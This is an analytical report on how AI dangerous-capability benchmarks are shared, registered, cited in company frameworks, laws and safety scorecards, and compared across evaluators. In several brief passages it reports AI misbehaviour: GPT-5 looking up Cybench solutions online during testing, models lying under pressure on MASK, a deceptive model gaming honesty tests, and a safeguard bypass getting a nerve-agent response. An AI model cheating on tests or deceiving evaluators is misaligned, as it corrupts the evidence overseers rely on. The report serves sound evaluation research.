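Inspect Evals has a page for *ContractBench*, for example, a set of 33 tasks that check whether AI agents use temporary data before it expires and pass data on without corrupting it. To run the test, an evaluator first downloads the outside repository, switches to the recorded version and installs its software. The page includes a warning to review the code before doing this.

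Tests already in the shared package still work as before, so Cybench keeps its one-line command. A better hacking test released today would come with a few more steps and unfamiliar code to inspect. An experienced engineer can type the extra commands in a minute, but checking the code may take much longer.

However, the new system admits tests that the old one would probably have rejected. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* gives priority to established tests from major AI companies, credible academic groups or well-known safety organisations. It generally excludes tests by individuals if nobody else has published or adopted them, and it expects existing results for at least one leading model. These rules favour tests that already have a following. Under the register, a researcher can get a new test for a neglected danger listed before the test is well known.

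As of the November 2026 release, the maintainers also accept changes to the shared code only from contributors they have approved in advance. Anyone else who finds a fault can report it and upload the records of the run that went wrong.

### What the entry checks look for

To enter the registry, an outside repository needs a standard installation file, a declaration that it uses Inspect, and tasks in Inspect's format. Inspect Evals then automatically checks that the submission adds no more than ten entries, that its file follows the required format, that the repository is public, that the recorded version exists, and that its names aren't already taken.

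Anthropic's model Claude also reviews the code of new entries and major changes. It checks that the tasks are present and look runnable, that the description matches what the code does, and that the code does not steal passwords, mine cryptocurrency or run model-written programs without a proper sandbox. It also looks for existing tests with similar names or titles, but only gives a warning if it finds one. A maintainer can overrule Claude if it blocks an entry, but the author has to fix any failure in the basic checks.

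None of these checks depends on which risk a test covers or how many similar tests the register already has. UK AISI's list has separate entries for the 2024, 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, an American school mathematics contest. A 2027 edition could join them because its name would be new. A test of whether models can help make a nerve agent would have to pass the same checks and would get no priority.

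Abbas and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the maintainers chose which tests to add partly to fill the least-covered areas, although the contribution guide does not list this as a priority. With a register, the mix of tests depends mostly on what authors decide to build and submit. The maintainers may introduce minimum standards for entry, but the ones they have described concern the quality of each test.

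The register is meant to help people share and find tests, so it would be unfair to call gaps in its coverage a failure. Rejecting a sound mathematics test would not produce a chemical weapons test. The problem arises if evaluators assume that someone has checked the list for gaps because it is long and varied.

### What is on the list

UK AISI's *Evals* page lists 222 entries that people can run with Inspect. Of these, 129 come from Inspect Evals and 93 from Harbor, a separate framework with its own collection of agent tasks. The table counts each entry once, under its main category. It leaves out ContractBench, which is in the register but not on the *Evals* page.

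| Main category | Inspect Evals | Harbor |
|---|---:|---:|
| Coding | 18 | 54 |
| Reasoning | 20 | 10 |
| Safeguards | 20 | 1 |
| Knowledge | 14 | 3 |
| Cybersecurity | 13 | 1 |
| Science | 11 | 9 |
| Assistants | 9 | 5 |
| Mathematics | 7 | 2 |
| Professional work and law | 6 | 6 |
| Scheming | 6 | 0 |
| Multimodal | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 129 | 93 |

Safeguards, cybersecurity and scheming (covertly pursuing goals that conflict with the wishes of a model's developers or users) make up 30% of the Inspect Evals entries, a substantial share for a collection that also serves general research. However, these labels overstate how much of the collection tests dangerous capabilities. Most of the safeguards entries test model behavior, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests or follows hidden instructions. Three safeguards entries concern animal welfare or moral uncertainty. The category also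 includes WMDP, although it measures knowledge.

Harbor's collection is much narrower. Coding accounts for 58% of its entries, and some benchmarks appear several times. FeatureBench and the reasoning game KUMO have four entries each, and SWE-gen, a set of software tasks, has five, one for each programming language or pair of languages. At least a dozen benchmarks, including GAIA, SWE-bench Verified and LAB-Bench, appear in both collections. Adding Harbor therefore increased the number of entries much more than the range of risks covered.

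In Manifund's *1 month full time contributing software to inspect*, a developer reports spending seven months on the project and writing an adapter for Harbor tasks. The company Meridian Labs then based its Inspect Harbor package on that work. Because the adapter handles a common format, nobody has to rewrite each Harbor test by hand, but it only works for tests that somebody has already made for Harbor.

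Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, runs another kind of registry. A benchmark's creator adds a settings file to the dataset, and the site checks the file on upload. The benchmark's maintainers can hide a model from the leaderboard Hugging Face publishes if they dispute the model's results, which gives them some control over the published scores as well as the test.

### Tests that are hard to put in a public collection

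Some tests are missing from public collections because their creators keep the questions private to stop models from learning the answers. Abbas and colleagues found that researchers restrict access in many ways, which makes results on these tests hard to get. They proposed a common, trusted system for running the tests, so that an evaluator could get a score without seeing the questions.

Other material is too hazardous to publish, such as the biology questions withheld from WMDP. Similar concerns may explain why the Virology Capabilities Test is absent, although UK AISI gives no reason on its page.

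RE-Bench is absent too. The list does include RExBench, an unrelated benchmark with a similar name that tests whether agents can extend published AI research. Only two RExBench tasks are on the list. Both need a powerful graphics processor, and one takes about two and a half hours even with a ready-made solution. The list also includes MLE-bench and PaperBench, so it covers some AI research skills, but an evaluator who relied on it would lack RE-Bench's comparison with human experts.

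Cost is also an obstacle to realistic hacking tests. In July 2026 the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, the model had to attack a simulated network by breaking in through a website, stealing login details, moving between machines and extracting data. TechInformed's *open weight ai model kimi k3 completes simulated network attack* reports that each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. The institutes estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, and the leading American models averaged 28.5.

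None of the cybersecurity entries on UK AISI's list tests a comparable attack on a whole network. Cybench and several others give the model separate challenges, which are easier to package and score. Uplift studies are even harder to distribute this way because they need human participants and sometimes a laboratory. One team could publish the instructions and analysis code, but another would still have to recruit people and run the trial.

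Copyright also limits what a collection can offer. Cybench no longer includes its MOTP challenge because of a software licence. According to an older version of the Inspect Evals front page, the dataset for MATH, a well-known mathematics benchmark, had gone offline because of a copyright complaint.

### Who uses the collection, and for what

US CAISI is the clearest example of one evaluator building on another's copy of a test. Michael Schmatz, who works on cyber and autonomous systems at UK AISI, wrote in support of Arcadia's appeal that CAISI based its version of Cybench on the public one in Inspect Evals. CAISI has published results for all 40 challenges, while the public version has had 39 since March 2026.

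CAISI used Cybench to compare American and Chinese models. In its assessment of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, CAISI reported that GPT-5 scored 73.5% on Cybench and Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40.0%. The other cybersecurity result in that comparison came from CVE-Bench, which is also in Inspect Evals.

This does not show that the registry caused CAISI to choose Cybench. CAISI may have chosen it for its reputation and then looked for working code. A ready-made Inspect version would have been convenient either way, because CAISI already ran its evaluations in Inspect, as its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains.

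The collection also arguably has less influence on coverage than its list of users suggests. Many of the uses Arcadia describes don't involve deciding which risks to test. Evaluators run a familiar benchmark to check that they have connected a new model correctly, or to investigate a strange result from another test. Researchers modify the tests to study whether models can tell that they are being evaluated, and engineers use them to compare ways of setting up an agent. Others copy the code as a starting point for new tests. Ole Jorgensen of UK AISI's chemical and biological team wrote that he used the collection to quickly test hypotheses about new models.

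CAISI began its evaluation of DeepSeek V4, another Chinese model, with a familiar benchmark but still used less common tests for its conclusions. It first reproduced the developer's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, to rule out errors in its own setup. It then ran agent tests that included PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, neither of which is on UK AISI's list.

That argument is strongest for government institutes, which have staff to write new tests and the means to run expensive ones. UK AISI and CAISI could build a simulated network when the public challenges were not enough. The same tests are also available to people with fewer resources, partly through commercial services such as Weights & Biases, whose evaluation platform offers tasks from Inspect Evals. What those people run may depend much more on what is already in the registry.

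## How company reports, safety frameworks and laws turn a benchmark into an expected test

Large developers can afford to write their own tests, but they keep reporting scores on the same public ones. They do this partly for convenience, but also because they look at each other's reports, make public promises and have legal duties, and because outside groups grade them.

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, examined the overlap in biology for the research group Epoch AI. They searched the latest system cards from eight developers for tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. They counted a test as a benchmark if it asked closed questions and software marked the answers. This is narrower than the usual definition, which also covers agent tasks such as Cybench.

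Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The three most common were the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), parts of LAB-Bench and parts of WMDP.

These percentages are based on short lists of tests. Anthropic reported ten biology tests for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini. If two of OpenAI's four were benchmarks, replacing one with an expert's attempt to extract dangerous help would have halved the share of benchmarks. Meta reported less, and Ho and Berg found nothing from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek about whether they had tested for biological risk. So the three tests were common only among the few companies that reported any.

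The audit also suggests why a company would copy its rivals' choice of tests. Ho and Berg considered o4-mini about as capable as Claude Opus 4, but could not tell how o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's private trial of whether a model helps people acquire bioweapons. Outsiders could compare models from different companies only on public benchmarks, so a company that wants its model compared with its rivals' has to run the same ones.

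### How far the tests overlap in 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) summarises the tests in nine developers' reports, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table draws on those summaries for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Meta's Muse Spark and xAI's Grok 4.1. It also draws on the later Grok 4.6 card and US CAISI's report on Kimi K2 Thinking.

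| Test | Subject | Reports that name it |
|---|---|---|
| VCT | Virology troubleshooting | Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1, Grok 4.6, GPT-5.5 (related questions) |
| Cybench | Hacking | Claude Opus 4.7, Muse Spark, Grok 4.1, CAISI on Kimi K2 Thinking |
| LAB-Bench | Biology research | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.6, GPT-5.5 (open-ended version) |
| MLE-bench | AI research | GPT-5.5, Muse Spark |
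| CVE-Bench | Hacking | GPT-5.5, CAISI on Kimi K2 Thinking |
| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge | Grok 4.1, Grok 4.6 |
| RE-Bench | AI research | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| CyberGym | Finding software flaws | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| MASK | Honesty | Grok 4.1 |

None of these tests appears for all five developers. VCT comes closest, with four. The fifth, Meta, may also use it, but the index describes Meta's biology tests by type ("wet-lab debugging") without naming them. WMDP and RE-Bench, two of the best-known suites, each appear for only one developer.

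The overlap was somewhat greater in late 2025, when the Future of Life Institute made a similar comparison of earlier models. Google DeepMind and xAI both used WMDP, Anthropic still used part of LAB-Bench, and both Anthropic and OpenAI used the programming test SWE-bench Verified as evidence about AI research. By June 2026 Google DeepMind had dropped WMDP, Anthropic had dropped LAB-Bench, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI listed SWE-bench Verified under AI research. All four companies still used VCT or a closely related test.

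Government testers have also stopped using some common tests. CAISI later ran PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond on DeepSeek V4, and neither test appears in the index for any of the five developers.

Private tests make up much of the rest of the developers' reports. The index lists nine kinds of biology evidence for GPT-5.5, and only two are versions of the three suites that Ho and Berg found to be most common. For Claude Opus 4.7, one of the five kinds listed is. For AI research, OpenAI tests whether models can diagnose real bugs from its own experiments, a test no other company could copy.

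So the developers' test lists differ, but the results that outsiders can compare come from a few suites, mainly VCT and Cybench. This will not stay true for long. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes new models that OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Meta had released by July, and each release is an opportunity to change the tests again.

A developer can also report a score on one of these tests without having been checking for danger. The Chinese company Z.ai reported that its GLM-5 model scored 43.2% on CyberGym, but presented the result as an achievement, and the index does not count it as a risk assessment.

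### xAI's framework from 2025 to 2026

A company can go further and name a test in its safety framework. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, published a draft framework in February 2025 and revised it in August 2025, December 2025 and June 2026.

| Version | Public capability tests named | Scores that decide a release |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 (draft) | VCT, WMDP, LAB-Bench, BioLP-bench, Cybench | Example limits for each, and for lying on MASK |
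| August 2025 | VCT, WMDP, BioLP-bench, Cybench | Lying on MASK below 50%; answers on a private refusal test below 5% |
| December 2025 | VCT, WMDP, BioLP-bench, Cybench | Same as August |
| June 2026 | None | No numbers |

xAI's draft *Risk Management Framework* said the company's safeguards would be "adequate only if" benchmark scores stayed within certain limits. It left the limits open, writing each as "X%" with examples of 15% for VCT, 65% for WMDP's biology questions and 30% for Cybench.

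The example limit for VCT was below the experts' average of 22.1% and far below the 35.4% that the best models had already reached. xAI may have meant the limit to apply to models with their safeguards switched on, which would refuse many of the questions. The draft applied only to future models, and xAI reserved the right to release a model with a worrying score if it expected the benefits to outweigh the risks.

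By August xAI had removed the example limits. Its *Risk Management Framework* (2025) named every capability test from the draft except LAB-Bench but set only two numerical conditions for release. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on a private biology and chemistry test that xAI had developed with SecureBio, and it had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK. The company planned to add more thresholds. Four months later, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) still had only those two conditions and repeated the plan to add more.

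MASK measures whether a model lies under pressure. The model first answers a question asked neutrally, which shows what it believes, then answers it again in a situation that encourages a false answer. In one item, the model plays a marketing assistant at San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the model's answer in that role differs from its neutral answer, MASK counts it as a lie.

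AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, written about two weeks after the August version, criticizes the choice of both test and number. A loss-of-control test should mainly detect models that pursue their own goals while behaving well enough to win people's trust. Such a model could easily pass MASK, because it would have every reason to be honest during a test. MASK mostly measures whether a model puts following instructions ahead of telling the truth.

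The limit is also looser than it sounds, because evading a question doesn't count as lying. On MASK, Grok 2 lied 63% of the time, was honest 14% and evaded the question 23%. A model that lied 49% of the time and evaded the rest of the questions would pass without answering any honestly.

### Naming a test and acting on its score

xAI's versions show that a framework can commit a company to a test in several strengths. The weakest commitment is to name it. From August 2025, xAI said that it used VCT and Cybench, but no score on either, however high, would by itself have stopped a release. In December the company added that its reviews before release would consider benchmark results such as WMDP scores. That gave WMDP some role in the decision without saying which score would change it. Only MASK and the private refusal test had a number attached, so if AI Lab Watch is right about MASK, one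 of the company's two firm limits was on a test with little connection to catastrophe.

Other developers mix these levels as well. Google DeepMind compares RE-Bench scores with an alert threshold. Anthropic reported results on AI research tasks for Claude Opus 4.7, but the Future of Life Institute notes that the company did not use them to decide whether the model had crossed its threshold for automated research. Anthropic relied instead on the pace of improvement in a combined capability index and on the judgment of a senior official. It also reported Cybench results, although its framework has no formal threshold for hacking. Including a test in a system card shows that the developer considers it worth reporting, but does not show that a bad result would change anything.

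xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), effective from 30 June, names no benchmark at all. xAI wrote that it "may utilize public and internal benchmarks" for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and that the final decision on a threshold reflects an overall judgment of the evidence.

The Grok 4.6 card came after this version and still includes VCT and WMDP. It also includes LAB-Bench, which the company had removed from its list in August 2025. This company, at least, seems to have kept running the tests out of habit, without a written commitment.

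### What the laws require

Companies that voluntarily sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The provisions that the Future of Life Institute quotes require signatories to run evaluations that are at least state of the art and include open-ended testing. Signatories must also aim for internal validity (the test measures what it is supposed to), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility.

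The code also requires companies to elicit a model's capabilities with methods that minimise the chance of underestimating the model or of the model deceiving its testers. These methods should match what a likely misuser could do. A company that ran WMDP once with a basic prompt would have trouble arguing that it had met this standard, even though the test is respectable.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, mainly requires disclosure. By the time a large developer releases a new or substantially changed frontier model, it must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow its own framework. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level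 help with a weapon of mass destruction, certain serious crimes or cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's or user's control. New York and Illinois have similar reporting rules.

None of these provisions names a specific benchmark. The code comes closest by listing acceptable methods, including question sets, benchmarks, agent tasks and uplift studies, but companies choose which tests to run.

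The laws can still push companies towards common tests. Companies must defend their evaluations as state of the art, which is easier if their main competitors use the same ones, and results are easier to reproduce on a public test that anyone can run. But the code also requires open-ended testing, which a fixed set of multiple-choice questions cannot provide, and it is hard to call a test state of the art if every leading model gets nearly full marks.

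California's law requires a company to summarise the assessments that its own framework calls for. If the company commits to a WMDP test in its framework, readers of the report can look for the result, but if it commits only to suitable benchmarks, it can summarise whichever ones it picked. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company not to name specific benchmarks in its framework.

There is little evidence that this explains xAI's June 2026 revision. In the December version, xAI declared that it complied with California's law while still naming four public capability tests, so that law did not force it to remove the names. The June version borrows heavily from the EU code, and its list of possible evaluation methods matches the code's examples almost word for word, in the same order. xAI gives no reason for the change, but it may have been preparing for European enforcement, or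 it may have wanted the freedom to replace tests that had become too easy.

In China, law has more clearly turned an optional method into an expected one. Binding rules on generative AI require some providers to assess the security of their services, and a separate technical standard, officially only a recommendation, describes how. According to the Future of Life Institute, regulators refer to the standard when they judge whether a company has followed the binding rules. Ignoring it therefore carries a legal risk. These rules do not cover the severe risks that VCT or Cybench address, and China has no binding national rules that explicitly do. European regulators could produce the same effect if they began treating certain benchmarks as normal evidence of compliance.

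### How scorecards reward particular tests

Public rankings have no legal force, but they put pressure on companies. For the 2026 *AI Safety Index*, released in July, a panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, from whistleblower policies to military work. AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) brought the ranking to general readers and reported that Anthropic had come first.

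For dangerous capability evaluations, the experts received a grid with a column for each company and a row for each kind of risk. The grading guide called for comprehensive, valid and reproducible tests with independent review, and companies did not earn marks for using any particular suite. But the grid made omissions easy to see, with cells that read "Not Mentioned". One reviewer complained of "gaping holes" in xAI's testing, including the absence of any data on AI research. The reviewers placed OpenAI first in this area partly because it covered more risks, even though its cell for manipulation was blank.

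In this part of the index, a company gains more from filling an empty row than from adding another hacking test. This counteracts the narrowing that shared tests can cause, but only for the rows the organisers chose. One reviewer objected that the companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and do not explain how they select the risks.

The index's section on current harms favours specific tests much more directly. Four of its nine indicators are fixed collections of public tests: Stanford University's HELM Safety and AIR-Bench, TrustLLM, and a dashboard from the Center for AI Safety. A company would get no credit under these indicators for excellent work on some other safety test. The Future of Life Institute's recommendations to Mistral, which finished last overall, include improving its "weak safety benchmark performance".

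A scorecard can give an existing suite a new purpose. For one test on the dashboard, the Center for AI Safety had experts pick out the VCT questions that a model should refuse because the answers could help an attacker. It now measures how often models refuse them. Lower scores are better, so the score appears to be the percentage of these questions that a model fails to refuse. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 42.3, GPT-5.5 scored 84.0, and the DeepSeek and Mistral models both scored 100. A developer can improve its result by training a model to refuse more virology questions, including those from scientists with good reasons to ask.

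The scores also need more care than a ranking invites. Gemini 3.1 Pro received 0.00 on BBQ, a test of social bias that is one of the five parts of HELM Safety. Its average for the five parts appears as 0.87. The true average of the five would be

$$\frac{0.87+0.93+0.00+0.94+0.75}{5}\approx 0.70,$$

whereas 0.87 is the average of the other four. Because BBQ requires the model's answer to match the expected one exactly, a zero from such a capable model looks more like a formatting problem than extreme prejudice, and leaving it out may well have been right. But the index prints the two numbers together, and a reader who saw only one of them would get a very different impression of Google's model.

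The effect of any of these tests on a company's grade is hard to determine because the reviewers chose their own weights. Several stressed that users can be seriously harmed despite good benchmark scores, and one described passing the tests as "basic functionality".

### What a named test lets outsiders check

One argument for common tests, despite the worry about them, is that other people can check a commitment to a named public test. Reviewers in the *AI Safety Index* criticised most frameworks for being hard to check, because their thresholds rarely contain numbers and the public cannot tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards.

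Readers learn little from a number if the test behind it is private. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic set the threshold in its bioweapons acquisition trial at five times the performance of people who had only the internet. Ho and Berg note that this baseline was 25%, which puts the threshold at 125%. That might make sense if the scale goes above 100%, but Anthropic published neither the scale's range nor the marking scheme. With a public benchmark, readers can usually at least look at sample questions.

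xAI's two release conditions allow a direct comparison. In May 2026, while the December framework was still in force, the Center for AI Safety's dashboard gave Grok 4.3 a score of 48.3% on MASK. If the dashboard counts lies in the same way as xAI, the model met the company's limit by less than two percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 53.8%, would have failed. Anyone who doubts these figures can run the test again.

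Nobody outside xAI and its partners could do the same for the private refusal test. xAI reported that Grok 4 answered at most about 1% of harmful questions. After xAI announced its safeguards, AI Lab Watch still got the model to respond to a plain request for instructions for making a nerve agent. One response cannot disprove a rate measured on questions that AI Lab Watch has never seen, though it does look bad for xAI.

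xAI's claims about hacking were no easier to check. In the Grok 4 card, it said that outside testing had found the model less capable than a human professional. The first version credited UK AISI with the testing, but within two days xAI had removed the institute's name while keeping the claim.

By contrast, the same critic could check Grok 4's hacking scores against the draft framework, because xAI had named the tests in advance. The scores were well above the draft's example limits, which the company had just dropped. xAI may have had a good reason to drop them, since they were only examples and the tests may no longer have been informative. But outsiders could see the change and ask about it. The Grok 4.6 card compares scores with danger thresholds in the company's framework, but the June 2026 framework doesn't include the figures a reader would need to repeat the comparison.

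Public tests also have limits as a check. Developers often measure dangerous capabilities on a version of the model that does not refuse requests, which most outsiders cannot obtain. Someone who runs VCT on the public version may get a lower score because the model refuses to answer. MASK avoids this problem because it tests how the released model behaves, but that does not make it a good measure of whether people could lose control of the model.

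Companies also have a legitimate reason not to commit permanently to a test that may soon be too easy. In its February 2025 draft, xAI sensibly kept the right to change its benchmarks and limits, but promised to publish any important change within a reasonable time. A dated public list of current tests and limits would let a company replace an outdated benchmark while showing everyone else what it replaced and when.

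## What reuse saves, and when shared scores can be compared

Besides letting outsiders check a company's promises, a public test spares each organisation the cost of writing its own. Suppose a suite costs $C$ to build and $c$ to adopt, which covers installing it, connecting it to models and learning how it works. If $n$ organisations each build their own suite, they spend $nC$. If they share one, they spend $C+nc$. Sharing therefore saves

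$$nC-(C+nc)=(n-1)C-nc.$$

Li and colleagues put the cost of building WMDP at more than $200,000. If we take $200,000 as a realistic cost for such a test, five organisations would spend $1 million building their own. If they shared one test and each spent $10,000 adopting it, they would spend $250,000 in total. Sharing would save money as long as adoption cost each organisation less than $160,000.

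The formula overstates what sharing saves, though, because few of the five organisations would have found $200,000 for their own test of hazardous knowledge. Sharing gives an organisation with $30,000 to spend a test it would otherwise have gone without. The $1 million would also have bought five different tests, which would probably not all have had the same mistakes.

Expert time can be harder to replace than money. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) reports that METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts at RE-Bench from 61 human experts. Anyone who runs the tasks under the same conditions can reuse the results of those 568 hours of skilled work. Upkeep is also cheap when many users share it. Arcadia had £53,000 to maintain Inspect Evals for three months in 2025, which works out at under £2,400 a year for each test, though Arcadia considered that too little.

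Shared software can also reduce the work of making new tests. Teams that wrote hacking tests for AI agents used to begin each one by building sandboxes, connecting agents to models and writing scripts to run everything. According to UK AISI's *Inspect Cyber*, this repeated work took time away from designing the systems that the agent would attack, and made results harder to reproduce. The institute's Inspect Cyber package replaces much of this work with two configuration files, one for the evaluation and one for its infrastructure. It also helps test writers make variants with different prompts and confirm that a challenge is solvable. UK AISI had already used it for several months, on tests ranging from capture-the-flag challenges to simulated company networks.

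A ready-made copy of Cybench makes the usual test easier to run, whereas Inspect Cyber lets evaluators write a different one with less work. In the earlier toy example, the more informative new test lost because it cost 6 to build. If it had cost 1, its net benefit would have been 9, and the evaluator would have chosen it over the older test, which had a net benefit of 8.

### Seven models on the same tasks

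Reuse also makes comparison possible. In its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI published the percentage of tasks that seven models from four developers each solved on two hacking benchmarks.

| Model | Developer | Cybench | CVE-Bench |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 73.5 | 65.6 |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | 49.5 | 42.2 |
| Opus 4 | Anthropic | 46.9 | 66.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | 40.0 | 50.5 |
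| DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek | 40.0 | 36.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | DeepSeek | 35.5 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 16.7 | 26.7 |

If each developer had reported results only on its own test, readers could have compared just four of the 21 pairs of models, one pair from OpenAI's two models and three from DeepSeek's three. Common tests let them compare all 21.

The two benchmarks rank some models differently. On Cybench, gpt-oss is slightly ahead of Opus 4, but on CVE-Bench it is more than 24 points behind. Kimi K2 Thinking ties with DeepSeek V3.1 on Cybench but leads it by almost 14 points on CVE-Bench, an improvement that the Cybench scores alone would not have shown. Small gaps deserve little weight, since five percentage points on a test with 40 challenges is only two challenges. GPT-5's score may also reflect some outside help, because CAISI found three instances of it looking up solutions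 on the internet.

Comparison becomes harder when developers choose which benchmarks to report. By DeepSeek's own results, its V4 model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI ran a suite it had committed to in advance and found V4 closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI highlights three benchmarks on which V4 did worse. It built two of them, and two of the three are not public, so outsiders cannot fully check CAISI's eight-month estimate.

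CAISI's scores, like any evaluator's, also depend on whether all models get the same prompts, tools and budget or each gets the setup in which it performs best. For V4, CAISI controlled the budget and the agent software to keep the results comparable. It notes that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of choices like these.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to always mark answers in the same way, but to decide how strictly to standardise prompts and settings based on what they want to learn.

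The test setup can affect a score as much as the choice of model. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the scaffold, the software that gives an agent its tools and instructions, moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI found these two models 6.8 points apart on that benchmark, so a different scaffold might have closed the gap or widened it considerably.

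### Two RE-Bench scores for one model

Scores can diverge much further when different organisations run the test. In its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic said it had run a "modified subset" of RE-Bench, four of the seven tasks. The model averaged 0.24, where 1 corresponds to an expert's solution. An earlier model, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 0.21 in Anthropic's tests, but METR had obtained 0.51 for it on the same four tasks, a difference about ten times as large as the one Anthropic found between the two models. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, a critical review of developers' tests, pointed out the discrepancy between Anthropic's and METR's scores.

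Anthropic attributed the mismatch to "internal infrastructural differences" and warned that its scores were not directly comparable to METR's. The reviewer called this explanation disappointing and argued that Anthropic's results would be close to meaningless if poor elicitation caused most of the mismatch. He also said that METR's way of reporting scores seemed complicated and admitted that he had not investigated it.

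METR's scoring could explain much of the gap because METR, like Google DeepMind, counts the best of several short attempts. In its tests of DeepSeek-V3, for example, an eight-hour score was the best of 16 half-hour attempts. A hypothetical model that scores 0.84 on a quarter of its attempts and 0 on the rest would average 0.21. Its best of three attempts would average 0.49, and its best of four 0.57. Counting the best of a few attempts could therefore produce a gap this large without any difference in prompts or tools. Anthropic's report does not describe its modifications or discuss METR's figure, so readers can't tell how much of the gap comes from scoring.

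Elicitation can have effects this large. According to the same review, Meta tested its models on CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests, and concluded from their low scores that the models were unlikely to disrupt cybersecurity. When other researchers reran the tests but let the models reason step by step and use tools, the score on one test rose from 5% to 100%.

### Token budgets

Evaluators limit how many tokens, steps or dollars an agent can use so that tests remain affordable. Until recently, these limits rarely affected the result because many models got stuck early. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that this changed with models released around November 2025. Working with the security company Irregular, the institute found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget on hacking tasks. Models solved about 8% of UK AISI's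 tasks only after the institute raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

Success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. If $S(T)$ is the success rate with a budget of $T$ tokens, then

$$S(T)=S(T_0)+b\log_2\frac{T}{T_0},$$

where $T_0$ is a starting budget and $b$ is the gain from each doubling. UK AISI gives the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and might solve 30% with 50 million. By the formula, it would solve 17.5% with 10 million. Three evaluators could honestly publish these three scores for the same model on the same tasks, and a danger threshold of 20% would catch only one of them.

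Low token limits can also make progress look slower than it is, because newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones did. CAISI allowed DeepSeek V4 and the models it was compared with 1 million tokens per hacking challenge, using a weighted count that is not directly comparable to UK AISI's. If newer models also gain more from larger budgets on CAISI's challenges, the gap between the newest and oldest models may be larger than its scores suggest.

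The evidence comes only from hacking tasks, and UK AISI notes that METR's results suggest the pattern may not hold for all software engineering. The samples were also too small to estimate success rates precisely. But the direction is clear enough that UK AISI wants evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, steps, time and spending. Evaluators still report these limits inconsistently.

Larger token budgets are affordable for a single attempt. With a budget of 50 million tokens, UK AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average, and none cost more than $60. A test with 40 challenges and ten attempts at each would therefore cost about $4,000 per model.

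Irregular proposes choosing a token limit by the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost should fall at first, as a larger budget lets more attempts succeed, then rise when the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that still fail. The limit with the lowest cost per success is a sensible choice if money is tight, but the model may score higher with a larger budget. Its highest possible score matters more if an attacker would pay for a rare success.

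### Missing tasks

Evaluators often run only part of a benchmark. Inspect Evals leaves out one Cybench challenge, and *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), which combines several hacking tests, includes only 35 Cybench challenges. Anthropic used four RE-Bench tasks, Google DeepMind used five, and METR used six in its DeepSeek-V3 report. METR left out the task about predicting training settings because models often did well on it by luck, and counting the best attempt would have rewarded that luck.

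The effect of omitting tasks on a score depends on how many are missing and which ones. A model that solves 20 of 40 challenges scores 50%. If an evaluator drops five challenges, the score could be from 43% to 57%. Epoch AI mentions a milder case, in which OpenAI ran 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems. For a model that solves 70% of the full set, those omissions would change the score by less than four points.

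A deliberate selection can change the score much more. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 42 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that would each take a person more than an hour, and it solved 23% of them. CAISI reports 66.7% for Opus 4 on SWE-bench Verified. Comparing the two figures would exaggerate the difference between the models, because Anthropic had removed the easy tasks.

The rules for submitting answers vary too. The Stanford team originally gave each agent one attempt at a Cybench challenge. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which studies the cost of using security agents, let each agent submit up to three answers per challenge and averaged results over three runs.

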